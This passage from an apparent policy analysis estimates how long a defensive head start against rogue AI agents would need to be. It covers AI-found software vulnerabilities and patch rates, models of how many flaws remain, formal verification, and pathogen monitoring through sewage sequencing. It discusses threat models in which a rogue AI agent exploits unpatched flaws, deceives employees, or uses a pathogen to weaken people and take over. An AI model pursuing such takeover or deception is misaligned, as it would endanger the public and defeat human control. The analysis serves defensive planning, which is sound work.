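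Anthropic's response was to let maintainers do more of the checking. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a service that searches an open-source project on request and sends the results without human review. Curl's maintainers signed up, and on 5 November they received 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. (A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use.) Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdict:

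- 5 were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- 3 were not bugs at all;
- 1 was completely wrong, and the suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Stenberg called the quality of the reports high, and 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but he thought they described bugs as vulnerabilities much too often. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, though more often a person had to analyse a long report and write the fix. When he published the results, the maintainers still hadn't dealt with eleven of the bugs. He also suggested that the curl project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

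Curl is probably not typical. Its developers have spent three decades improving it, they recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, and Stenberg works on it full time. A less polished project might have more serious flaws and fewer people to repair them. Even curl's maintainers were under so much pressure that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July.

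### Were there really only 217 fixes?

The bleakest account of Glasswing comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 marked fixed, only 15 more than in September. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that fewer than 1% of the flaws had been repaired in seven months.

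Anthropic's figures support a less extreme conclusion. The company counted 629 patched flaws on the same day, nearly three times as many. Between the September and November counts, the dashboard total rose by 208 and the ledger total by only 15, so the ledger is a poor measure of how fast developers were working.

The ledger has lagged before. In June, VulnCheck found that the number of vulnerabilities marked fixed had stayed at 27 for nearly three weeks. Patrick Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's analyses, later noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September. He wondered whether Anthropic had used AI to compile it and reviewed the result too little. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

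Dividing the number of patches by the 37,966 candidates is also misleading. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Anthropic's models produce, before anyone has checked it. Developers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, so the 629 patches are about 12 per cent of the reports.

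VulnCheck also drew attention to about 1,650 entries marked as duplicates, which Anthropic defines as cases where two of its own findings turned out to be the same bug. They suggest careless counting rather than competition from other researchers. Garrity, however, took them as confirmation of his warning that if Anthropic sat on its findings, other people would find and fix the same flaws first. He gave better evidence for the warning elsewhere in his September analysis, where he identified 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

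None of these totals include the repairs partners made to their own software. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Outside Glasswing, business customers used another Anthropic product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports an even larger clean-up of Anthropic's own systems. The 18,000 figure is the company's own claim, and an "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability. The same article, from 30 November, still gives 5,087 reports and 629 patches for the open-source work.

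So 217 is too low, but the better figures aren't reassuring either. From May to November, the number of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week, while the number of patched flaws grew by about 23 a week. This gap may make patching look slower than it is, because some of the reports were very recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But a patch counts as soon as the developers release it, even if nobody installs it.

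It is also unclear how much danger the repairs removed. Garrity compared the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated for severity. The model rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published vulnerabilities, and argued that this undermines Anthropic's account of the danger. But the count could equally be low because the repairs came in time.

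The most useful result for a defensive head start is that repair times differed between software owners. Companies that had the model, their own code and paid engineers repaired many flaws within weeks. When the finder had to rely on volunteer maintainers, most reported flaws were still unpatched after seven months. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion and says it will gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

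### Equipment that owners cannot simply patch

All this assumes that somebody can write a patch and that the owner can install it. For much of the world's equipment, at least one of these assumptions is false.

Power stations and factories use industrial controllers to operate valves, motors and switches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its guide to securing such equipment that the components last about 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five years for ordinary office technology. Operators can't restart a controller whenever a patch appears, because that may stop the process it runs. They often wait for planned maintenance, and they may need the manufacturer to test the patch first. Under its new disclosure rules, Anthropic will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

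Medical devices can require even more work per machine. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a security update for Abbott pacemakers implanted in about 465,000 patients in the United States. Doctors could not install it remotely, so each patient had to visit a clinic for an update that took about three minutes. Even if an AI system had written the update instantly, the number of appointments would have been the same.

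Sometimes the owner doesn't know which product contains the flaw. Stenberg describes a meeting with a huge American power infrastructure company whose scanner had found an old, vulnerable copy of curl's library on a Windows machine. The company asked him to update it, and he had to refuse. Thousands of Windows applications install their own copies of the library, and only the people who built that copy can replace it without risking a crash in the application. If the supplier has abandoned the product or gone out of business, the owner has to replace the application or leave the flaw in place.

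Such copies can survive for a very long time. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, became public in December 2021. Developers had built Log4j, a small logging program, into a vast number of products. A fix was available almost at once, but the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

Hardware flaws can be permanent. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the startup code of several generations of iPhone. Apple had stored that code in memory that can't be rewritten after manufacture, so no software update could remove the flaw, and it disappeared only as people replaced their phones. The exploit required physical access to the phone, which made it much less dangerous than one that works over the internet.

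Owners can still protect equipment they cannot repair by disconnecting it from the internet, restricting who may log in, and watching its network traffic for signs of an attack. Anthropic recommends such measures to all network defenders because they don't depend on any particular patch arriving in time. However, an attacker who gets past them can still use the unrepaired flaw.

### A worldwide replacement for comparison

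The move to quantum-resistant encryption shows how long it takes to change something in nearly every computer system. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that now protects most internet traffic, so governments want to replace it before such a computer exists. As with rogue agents, defenders are trying to finish before an attacker acquires a capability.

NIST asked researchers for new encryption methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. In March 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to work out by 2028 what they needed to replace, complete the most urgent replacements by 2031 and finish the rest by 2035. Designing the standards took eight years, and installing them will take about eleven on that schedule.

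Parts of the change have gone much faster. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic reaching its network used quantum-resistant encryption. A few browser makers and network companies had added it through ordinary software updates, without most of their users doing anything. The later dates are for systems that somebody has to find, test and perhaps replace individually.

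Eleven years may be too pessimistic for an emergency. Nobody has yet demonstrated a quantum computer that can break this encryption, so owners have little reason to interrupt other work, and they can save money by waiting until old equipment wears out. Governments facing an imminent threat could pay them to act sooner. But the comparison is too optimistic in one way, because everyone moving to the new encryption can use the same few standards, while each of the thousands of flaws that AI systems find needs its own repair.

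### How long would the software work take?

Suppose the world's software counts as secure enough once developers have fixed the flaws that Anthropic has already reported to open-source projects and owners have installed those fixes on 95 per cent of the affected systems. This goal is modest because it leaves out most of the unreviewed candidates and everything that a stronger model might find later. The ranges below are calculations and judgements based on the evidence above, not forecasts taken from any source.

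| What has to be finished | Required time |
|---|---|
| Repairs released for shared software | about 6 months to 4 years |
| Those repairs installed in large organisations | about 1 to 6 years |
| The slowest systems repaired or replaced | about 10 to 15 years |

On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws in shared software had no known patch. Developers had been patching about 23 a week since May, and at that rate they would need almost four years to finish, even if no new reports arrived. If curl's experience is typical and only 11 per cent of the reports are real vulnerabilities, about 500 would need repair. Developers could repair those in roughly five months if they put them first, though releasing the fixes would take a little longer. More paid maintainers could shorten both times.

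Large organisations can install the early repairs while developers are still writing the later ones, but they cannot finish until after the last release. If they patched half of their remaining systems every 43 days, they would have patched 95 per cent in about six months. They will probably slow down, because the most difficult systems are usually left until last. Two years is a more cautious estimate, since the organisations in Verizon's study had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The range in the second row adds six months to the lower figure for shared software and two years to the higher one.

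The estimate for the slowest systems is based on how long industrial equipment lasts, and the eleven-year encryption timetable falls within it. The estimate applies only if the equipment has to be repaired or replaced. A utility that can safely disconnect an old controller from outside networks might protect it in weeks, although its engineers would lose remote access and an intruder inside the plant could still reach it. There is no good estimate of how long it would take to do this everywhere. The slowest systems need not delay the rest of the work if isolation protects them well enough, but if it doesn't, and an attacker needs only one of them, software would require a head start of more than a decade.

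## Can defence against AI attackers ever be finished?

The estimates for software cover only flaws already reported. But programmers keep writing new code, and stronger AI models may find flaws that today's models miss. If there are always more flaws to fix, no head start is long enough to fix them all, and defenders have to keep pace with attackers indefinitely.

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, believes that defence against AI attackers can very nearly be finished. Its *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) argues that "the defects are finite" and that AI can now find them all. (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's developers.) Until recently, automated tools missed many flaws that a skilled person could find. An attacker could spend months of expert labour looking for a single flaw, while the developers could not spend that much labour looking for all of them.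 That advantage shrinks if AI can find every flaw with little labour. Mozilla adds that AI has found no flaw in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found. It doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds of flaw, because people designed the browser in modules that people can understand.

This view may be wrong because Firefox keeps changing, and each change can add flaws. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that programming with AI could produce software too complex for people to understand. The flaws might then become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. The results from one model are also weak evidence about what a much stronger one would find.

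### A model of the stock of flaws

Let N be the number of flaws in a program that its developers have not yet removed. New code adds *a* flaws a year, and developers remove flaws at a yearly rate *r* in proportion to how many there are. N then changes at the rate

dN/dt = a − rN.

When N equals a/r, developers remove flaws exactly as fast as new code adds them, so N stops changing. If the program starts with N₀ flaws, the number after *t* years is

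N(t) = a/r + (N₀ − a/r)e^(−rt).

At a rate of 0.5, with no new flaws, 61 per cent of the flaws would be left after a year rather than half, because the rate applies to a stock that shrinks during the year. The rate can also be higher than 1. At 2.5, half the flaws would be gone in a little over three months.

The table applies the formula to an invented program that starts with 1,000 flaws.

| New flaws a year (a) | Removal rate (r) | N settles at | Time to fall to 100 |
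|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.6 years |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 11 months |
| 200 | 0.5 | 400 | never |
| 200 | 2.5 | 80 | 18 months |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 400 | never |

If no new flaws appear, removing existing ones five times as fast cuts the time for a 90 per cent reduction from 4.6 years to 11 months. If an attacker needs only a single flaw, the relevant target is fewer than one remaining. Reaching that from 1,000 flaws takes three times as long as a 90 per cent reduction, about 14 years at the slower rate and 2.8 years at the faster one.

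The last row shows how AI-written code could cancel the gain. If AI lets developers remove flaws five times as fast but also write five times as much code, with the same number of flaws per line, the program settles at 400 flaws, the same as without AI. If AI-written code had half as many flaws per line, developers could write ten times as much code before losing the whole gain.

Defenders would still be slightly better off than before. The average flaw lasts 1/r years, so its lifetime would fall from two years to about five months, and flaws that an attacker hoards for later use would expire sooner. This would be little help against an agent that can find and exploit a flaw on the same day.

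AI can also reduce *a*. Mozilla plans to have its system check each change to Firefox as developers add it. Flaws caught before release don't reach users, so they never enter the stock.

### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They separated the 87 that were already in the code when the study began from the 53 that arrived with later versions. The older group is a good test of the model with *a* set to zero, because nobody could add to it.

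Reports of the old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that about 68 per cent of all the old vulnerabilities had been found by the end. But progress was slow, and finding the first half of them took at least 2.6 years.

If *r* were constant, the drop from 58 to 28 would imply a rate of about 0.19 a year, and the 68 per cent estimate would imply about 0.15. A 90 per cent reduction would then take 12 to 15 years. Even that may be optimistic, because Ozment and Schechter found that models with a constant rate did not fit their data. Only one of the seven models they tried did, and in it each halving of the discovery rate takes longer than the one before, probably because people find the easy flaws first. The rate fell by slightly more than half during the study, and on the same curve the next halving would take about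 14 years.

The number of reports also depends on how hard people look, which nobody recorded. An earlier, more sceptical study, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. If so, fixing them would hardly reduce the number left to find.

Mythos has since found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, according to eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox*. Its age suggests that it entered the code in about 1999, soon after the start of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The removal rate for that flaw was effectively zero until a more capable tool searched the code.

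*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs had fewer known vulnerabilities per line of code as they aged, but newly written code did not become reliably safer. Half of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities lasted more than 477 days before developers released a patch, and half of Firefox's lasted more than 308. In the simple model, these times correspond to removal rates of about 0.5 and 0.8 a year. The true rates were probably lower, because Shi and colleagues could time only vulnerabilities that somebody had found, and they dated each one from the most recent change to the faulty code.

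The evidence is weaker on whether more code means proportionally more flaws. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant relationship between the amount of code that a version changed and the number of vulnerabilities it introduced, but they compared only eight versions. Overall, people reported about 6.6 vulnerabilities per million lines of new or changed code. The figure for individual versions ranged from zero to 33, so an estimate of how many flaws a large amount of AI-written code would bring could easily be several times too high or too low.

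### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is a more recent test case, in which AI did much of the searching for bugs. In February 2026 Mozilla fixed 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla received more than 100 bug reports in all and mobilised several engineering teams, much as it would for a security emergency. Two months later Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed the 271 vulnerabilities Mythos had found.

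The second search therefore found about twelve times as many vulnerabilities as the first. If the first had found nearly all of them, the second should have found few. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) classes 180 of the 271 as high severity, and some of the flaws that Mozilla fixed around this time were 15 and 20 years old. In practice, N is the number of flaws that the best available searcher can find, and it can jump when a stronger model appears.

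The stronger model may explain only part of the difference between the two searches. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* calls them comparable, but Mozilla changed its methods between them. It built a system that runs many AI searches in parallel and makes the model prove each suspected flaw with a working test. The system was already finding serious flaws with Opus 4.6 before Mozilla switched it to Mythos. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. About 37 of the April bugs were still found by older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to make it fail.

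One way to tell whether the supply of flaws is running out is to see how often separate searches find the same ones. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team has found 40 per cent of the first team's flaws. If it has found the same share of all flaws, there are 80 / 0.4, or 200, in total. If only four flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 2,000.

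Mozilla has reported a recent increase in duplicate bug reports, and now gives its own automated tools seven days to find a new flaw before outside researchers can claim a reward for it. This is mildly encouraging, because duplicates suggest that fewer flaws are left to find. But two teams using the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws no matter how many others remain, so the overlap makes the total look smaller than it is. Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws.

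The removal rate also depends on labour. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and they worked long days. In an older study of 292 Mozilla vulnerability reports, *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. If that still holds, removing flaws five times as fast may take about five times as many people, unless AI does much of the repair work. The volunteers who asked Anthropic to slow its reports during Project Glasswing did not have that many people to call on.

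Developers can sometimes block many flaws at once without finding each one. Firefox displays websites inside a sandbox, an isolated process that limits what a malicious page can reach. Researchers had escaped from it several times by tampering with prototypes, shared templates from which other objects in a program take their properties. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nothing could alter them, rather than fixing each case separately. Engineers later read the records of the AI searches for flaws and saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed. The change had blocked flaws that nobody had found, and it would presumably block many of a stronger model's attempts too.

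### When both sides search harder

Attackers can use the same tools as defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when both sides invest more in finding flaws, attackers gain at first and defenders later.

In their model, a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

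S = A × (N − D) / N.

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10 at random, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. When both sides have searched only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it discovers. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain for the attacker to find alone.

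Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions. A wall along half a border is of limited use because the attacker can go round it, so completing it much more than doubles its value.

In the model, a head start helps because defenders who search first can get through the dangerous middle stage before attackers have the same tools. If the defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws and the attacker can find only 10, the attacker will have, on average, one flaw that the defender missed. If both sides had received the tools on the same day and each had found half the flaws, the average would be 25.

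Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If the first assumption is wrong, defenders do better, because an attacker with similar tools will tend to find flaws that the defender has already found. It is more worrying if the second is wrong. They conclude that automated searching would decisively favour defenders if it let them find the large majority of flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. In the flaw-stock model, this means keeping a/r small.

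The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has discovered it, although an attacker can use it until owners install the repair. Suppose the defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws but owners have installed repairs for only 30. An attacker that finds 90 would then have about 63 usable flaws, instead of the 9 given by the formula. Defenders therefore stay in the dangerous middle stage until most of the repairs are installed, which takes much longer than finding the flaws. Even if each side had found 99 flaws and every repair were installed, the attacker would still have about one usable flaw on average, which might be enough for an attack.

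### What a proof can settle

Searching a program for flaws cannot establish that none are left, but a mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of flaw. In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do and prove that its code always does it. A computer checks every step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the central part of an operating system and controls each program's access to memory and devices. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA completed the main proof in 2009. It covered about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years, and ruled out whole classes of common error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Researchers later proved that the kernel can keep programs separate, and for some processors they extended the proof to the compiled code that the machine runs.

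The code has no flaws that violate the properties the proof covers, and this stays true if engineers update the proof whenever they change the code. Verifying all software this way would take enormous effort. OpenBSD had about 10 million lines of code in 1998, and at seL4's effort per line a proof would have taken around 23,000 person-years. AI might reduce that greatly. A small proven component can also protect a much larger unverified system. In a US military research programme, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional attackers control of one part of its software. The attackers could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight.

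A proof that software meets its specification cannot show that the specification is right. If the specification for a chemical plant's control software lets a maintenance account open every valve, a program that meets it will let an intruder with that account do the same. Such proofs also assume that the hardware works as its makers describe. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, a set of attacks that exploit the way processors speed up their work to extract secrets, even when the software contains no ordinary bug. The original proof for seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, did not cover such attacks.

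People are harder to secure. An employee fooled by a forged phone call from the chief executive may hand over a password, and a verified program will then admit the attacker because the password is valid. Companies can train staff and require a second person to approve important actions, but new employees keep arriving, and a more persuasive AI system may deceive people whom earlier systems could not. In the model, this means *a* never reaches zero here.

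### Keeping ahead indefinitely

If the work never ends, defenders have to pass the head-start test, L ≥ T, again for each new level of AI capability, with working protection in place before attackers obtain that level. Similarly, in cybersecurity, Toner wants developers to build the new abilities of frontier models into widely deployed defensive software before those abilities become widely available for attack.

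Defenders must prepare for each level in less time than their head start at that level, and they also need enough capacity to keep up as new levels arrive. Suppose a new level appears every six months, attackers obtain it eight months after defenders do, and preparing for it takes seven months. A single team that can prepare for only one level at a time finishes the first a month early, the second exactly on time and the third a month late, and it falls another month behind with each level after that. A second team working in parallel would solve the problem. If preparation took nine months instead, attackers would have a month of opportunity at every level even if there were enough teams to start on each one immediately, unless the extra teams made each job shorter.

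These numbers are invented, and AI progress does not come in such regular steps. Toner warns that a new technique may suddenly make models that are already widely available much better at hacking. Defenders would then get no head start at that level of skill, no matter how far ahead their best model was.

Defences that only keep pace with the threat may not be enough either. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that the gap between AI capabilities and society's capacity to control them could already be unsafe, even if it never widens. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Their point still applies to software, because defenders start with decades of accumulated flaws. In the invented program with 200 new flaws a year and a removal rate of 2.5, it takes 18 months to get from 1,000 flaws to 100. A small permanent lead might hold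 the number there, but defenders need a longer head start to bring it down to that level.

Relying on a permanent lead also requires defenders to succeed every time. If they had an independent 95 per cent chance of being ready for each new level, their chance of being ready for ten in a row would be 60 per cent, and for twenty it would be 36 per cent. Those odds may be acceptable if being late leads to damage that people can repair, but they are too low if a single failure could let a rogue agent take over.

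A permanent lead of a few months suits a browser that updates itself, but not an industrial controller that stays in service for 10 to 15 years, because attackers would become much more capable before its owner replaced it. Such equipment needs protection that still works against much stronger attackers, such as isolation from outside networks, a formally verified kernel, or a mechanical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far whatever the software commands. Defenders would do well to spend a long head start on these measures and fix quickly patchable flaws as part of ongoing work. They would also have to rely on these measures if the rogue agent were the frontier model itself, because they would then have no lead.

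## How long would a worldwide early-warning system for pathogens take to build?

A rogue agent that expected people to resist it might use a pathogen to weaken them. Pathogens reproduce, so a small attack can become a very large one, and they leave the agent's computers unharmed. The agent would need people to do the laboratory work, but it might hire or deceive them, or help people who already wanted to cause an epidemic. SecureBio, an American non-profit, reports in *Building a three day early warning* that frontier models now outscore every human expert it has tested in the expert's own field. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* describes one such test, in which 57 virologists wrote 322 multiple-choice questions and frontier models beat the vast majority of experts. Answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory work, so these scores probably overstate the present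 danger.

An early-warning system is meant to let people start responding to a pathogen while few are infected, for example with vaccines, masks and air cleaning. It cannot stop anyone from releasing the pathogen.

### From sewage to alarm

Most monitoring begins with sewage. People shed many viruses in their faeces, so one sewage sample from a treatment plant can contain traces of infections from across a whole city. Health workers can also collect waste from aircraft toilets, nasal swabs from arriving travellers, donated blood, or leftover samples from clinics.

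A laboratory then has to find the pathogen among an enormous quantity of genetic material from bacteria, food and human cells. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues compare the main methods in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026). PCR, the technique behind the most accurate COVID-19 tests, copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to measure. It is fast, cheap and very sensitive, but it finds only the pathogens that the test's designers chose in advance. Hybrid capture uses molecular probes to pull out material from a longer list of known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody has seen before, but it costs more and usually takes at least several days.

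The sequencing machine produces billions of reads, which are short strings of genetic letters. Software compares them with databases of known organisms, and can also look for signs of genetic engineering or for an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common each week. AI already does part of this analysis, but people still examine the most suspicious reads. They may need fresh samples or a newly designed PCR test to confirm a finding.

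A detection in November 2025 shows why confirmation matters. CASPER, a network of American laboratories that sequences sewage, found mumps virus downstream of an international airport. The virus differed from circulating strains and even more from the American vaccine, but it exactly matched a vaccine used in other countries, according to SecureBio (2026), which helps run the network. The source was probably a recently vaccinated traveller.

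Metagenomic sequencing helps most when a pathogen spreads for a long time before it makes people seriously ill. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. If a disease quickly puts many people in hospital, doctors may notice it before a laboratory sequencing sewage does.

### How much time does more sequencing buy?

Let *n* be the number of reads from a sample and *s* the pathogen's share of the genetic material. The expected number of telltale reads, K, is

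K = n × s.

The actual number varies by chance. Even when K is 3, there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing none.

The share *s* grows with the number of infections. Researchers describe this relation with RA(1%), which SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* defines as the fraction of reads that come from a pathogen when 1 per cent of people have it. For viruses that cause short infections, the 1 per cent refers to people who caught the virus that week.

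The best estimates of RA(1%) come from Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. They combined 481 samples from four earlier sewage studies with estimates of how many people had each of 11 viruses at the time. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, RA(1%) ranged from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. At the higher value, a sample of a billion reads would contain about 240 from the virus if 1 per cent of people caught it that week, and two or three if 0.01 per cent did. At the lower value, the sample would probably contain none in either case.

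Suppose that analysts add up the telltale reads from week to week and raise the alarm when they reach K. The number of reads they need each week is approximately

n = K / (RA(1%) × c),

where *c* is the percentage of the population that has caught the virus by then. With an alarm at 100 reads and the higher value of RA(1%), they need about 420 million reads a week to detect the virus by the time 1 per cent of people have had it. To detect it at 0.01 per cent, they need 42 billion. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Cost Estimate* (2024) finds the same inverse relation between sequencing and the share of people infected at detection. (The Nucleic Acid Observatory was the earlier name of SecureBio's detection project.)

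Ten times more sequencing lets analysts detect an outbreak at a tenth of the size. Exponentially growing infections take about 3.3 doubling times (log₂10) to grow tenfold, so if cases double every three days, the alarm comes about ten days earlier.

Getting results from samples faster would also give earlier warning. SecureBio's system usually takes 14 days to get from a sample to a result that officials can act on. If 0.01 per cent of people have caught the virus when the decisive sample is collected, about 0.25 per cent will have caught it 14 days later. If the result took three days, the figure would be 0.02 per cent. At this rate of spread, cutting the turnaround by 11 days helps as much as doing 13 times more sequencing.

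For a slow pathogen, more sequencing helps more than faster results. If cases double every 30 days, ten times more sequencing brings the alarm forward by 100 days, while the faster turnaround still saves only 11 days. A system designed for both fast and slow pathogens needs deep sequencing and quick results.

### What do sensitivity and speed cost?

Grimm and colleagues also estimated the cost of monitoring a single site for a year, with the alarm set at 100 reads. The ranges show how much the estimate changed depending on which earlier study they used.

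| Virus and method | Detected at 1% infected | Detected at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, metagenomic | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, metagenomic | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, hybrid capture | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it infects the gut, so people shed a lot of it into sewage. The large differences between studies may come from varying amounts of rain and farm waste in the sewers, or from how each laboratory prepared its samples. Hybrid capture makes sensitive monitoring affordable, but only because the probes in these studies targeted SARS-CoV-2. They might miss an engineered virus unlike any they were designed to detect.

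Sequencing prices have fallen since the earliest of these estimates. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) puts the price per billion genetic letters at about $3 on Illumina machines and about $300 on Oxford Nanopore machines, which are faster and better suited to nasal swabs. In the Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, sequencing swabs was about twice as sensitive as sequencing sewage at detecting a virus that sheds like SARS-CoV-2.

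According to *Nucleic Acid Observatory updates April 2025* (2025), the Observatory received $3.03 million to increase its pilot's sewage sequencing to three large runs a week. Its researchers expected this to flag a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2 per cent of people in the monitored areas had caught it. That could leave months to respond to a slow pathogen, but a virus that doubled every three days would grow fiftyfold in another 17 days, enough to infect everyone if nothing slowed it down.

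CASPER has sometimes done much better. SecureBio reports that the network's first detection of wild measles came from a single case among more than a million people. By March 2026 it had detected measles 21 times. But a few matching reads can be convincing for measles because it is a known virus, and analysts would want more evidence before announcing an unknown one. SecureBio also notes that nobody has counted the measles cases the network missed, so its sensitivity is unknown.

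A state-funded programme in Houston offers a much cheaper option. Adalja and colleagues say it can do metagenomic testing for as little as $500 a sample, and calculate that testing 1,000 sewage catchments twice a week at this price would cost $52 million a year. But if sequencing costs $3 per billion letters, $500 buys only about 550 million pairs of reads, even if collection and preparation are free. A network at this price could cover much of a country, but it would detect most respiratory viruses late.

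### How much of the world already has monitoring?

Most existing programmes test only for pathogens chosen in advance. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a sewage network that began in September 2020 by testing for SARS-CoV-2. It grew from 295 sites covering about 12 per cent of the population to 1,967 sites covering about 45 per cent in 2023, and had 1,871 sites with the same coverage in 2024 (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*). Its sites are mostly in cities, and sampling at treatment plants misses homes with septic tanks.

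The American metagenomic network, CASPER, is much smaller. It took samples from twenty cities in October 2025, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* (2025). By the end of that year it had sampled 27 sites in nine of the 50 states, serving 13 million people, or about 4 per cent of the US population.

The CDC also monitors travellers by collecting nasal swabs from volunteers and sewage from aircraft. It began planning this programme in early 2021 to find new SARS-CoV-2 variants (Friedman, Morfino and Ernst, *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program*). Three years later, the programme collected aircraft sewage at only four airports, with Chicago and Miami due to join (The Washington Times, 2024).

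The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to reduce its turnaround from 14 days to three within a year, raise its output to 80 billion read pairs a week, and take nasal swabs in three more cities. Federal funding, however, is falling. Adalja and colleagues report that the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency COVID-19 funds. It received about $155 million in the 2026 financial year, and the president requested $70 million for 2027, which Adalja and colleagues expect would drastically reduce coverage. Most of the federal money pays for tests of known pathogens.

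Other countries monitor sewage too, including some poor ones, but most programmes look only for specific pathogens (Grimm, Rothman and colleagues, 2026, *Deep metatranscriptomic sequencing data of wastewater from Los Angeles, USA, 2023–2024*). Metagenomic work outside the United States has often been research rather than continuous monitoring. *Unveiling the global urban virome through wastewater metagenomics*, for example, analysed sewage collected in 62 cities on six continents between 2017 and 2019. That study showed that sampling is possible in all those cities, but it doesn't provide ongoing warning of new outbreaks. Billions of people have toilets that don't drain into a sewer, so their countries would need to rely more on clinics, swabs and airports.

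### Equipment and staff

SecureBio says its detection project started in 2021. The project took about four years to build a network in twenty cities, but much of that time went into research that other countries need not repeat. Its best turnaround by March 2026 was seven days, which SecureBio plans to shorten mostly by transporting samples faster, automating laboratory work and reorganising its data processing. A fast pilot could therefore plausibly take one year, though SecureBio has yet to meet its own target.

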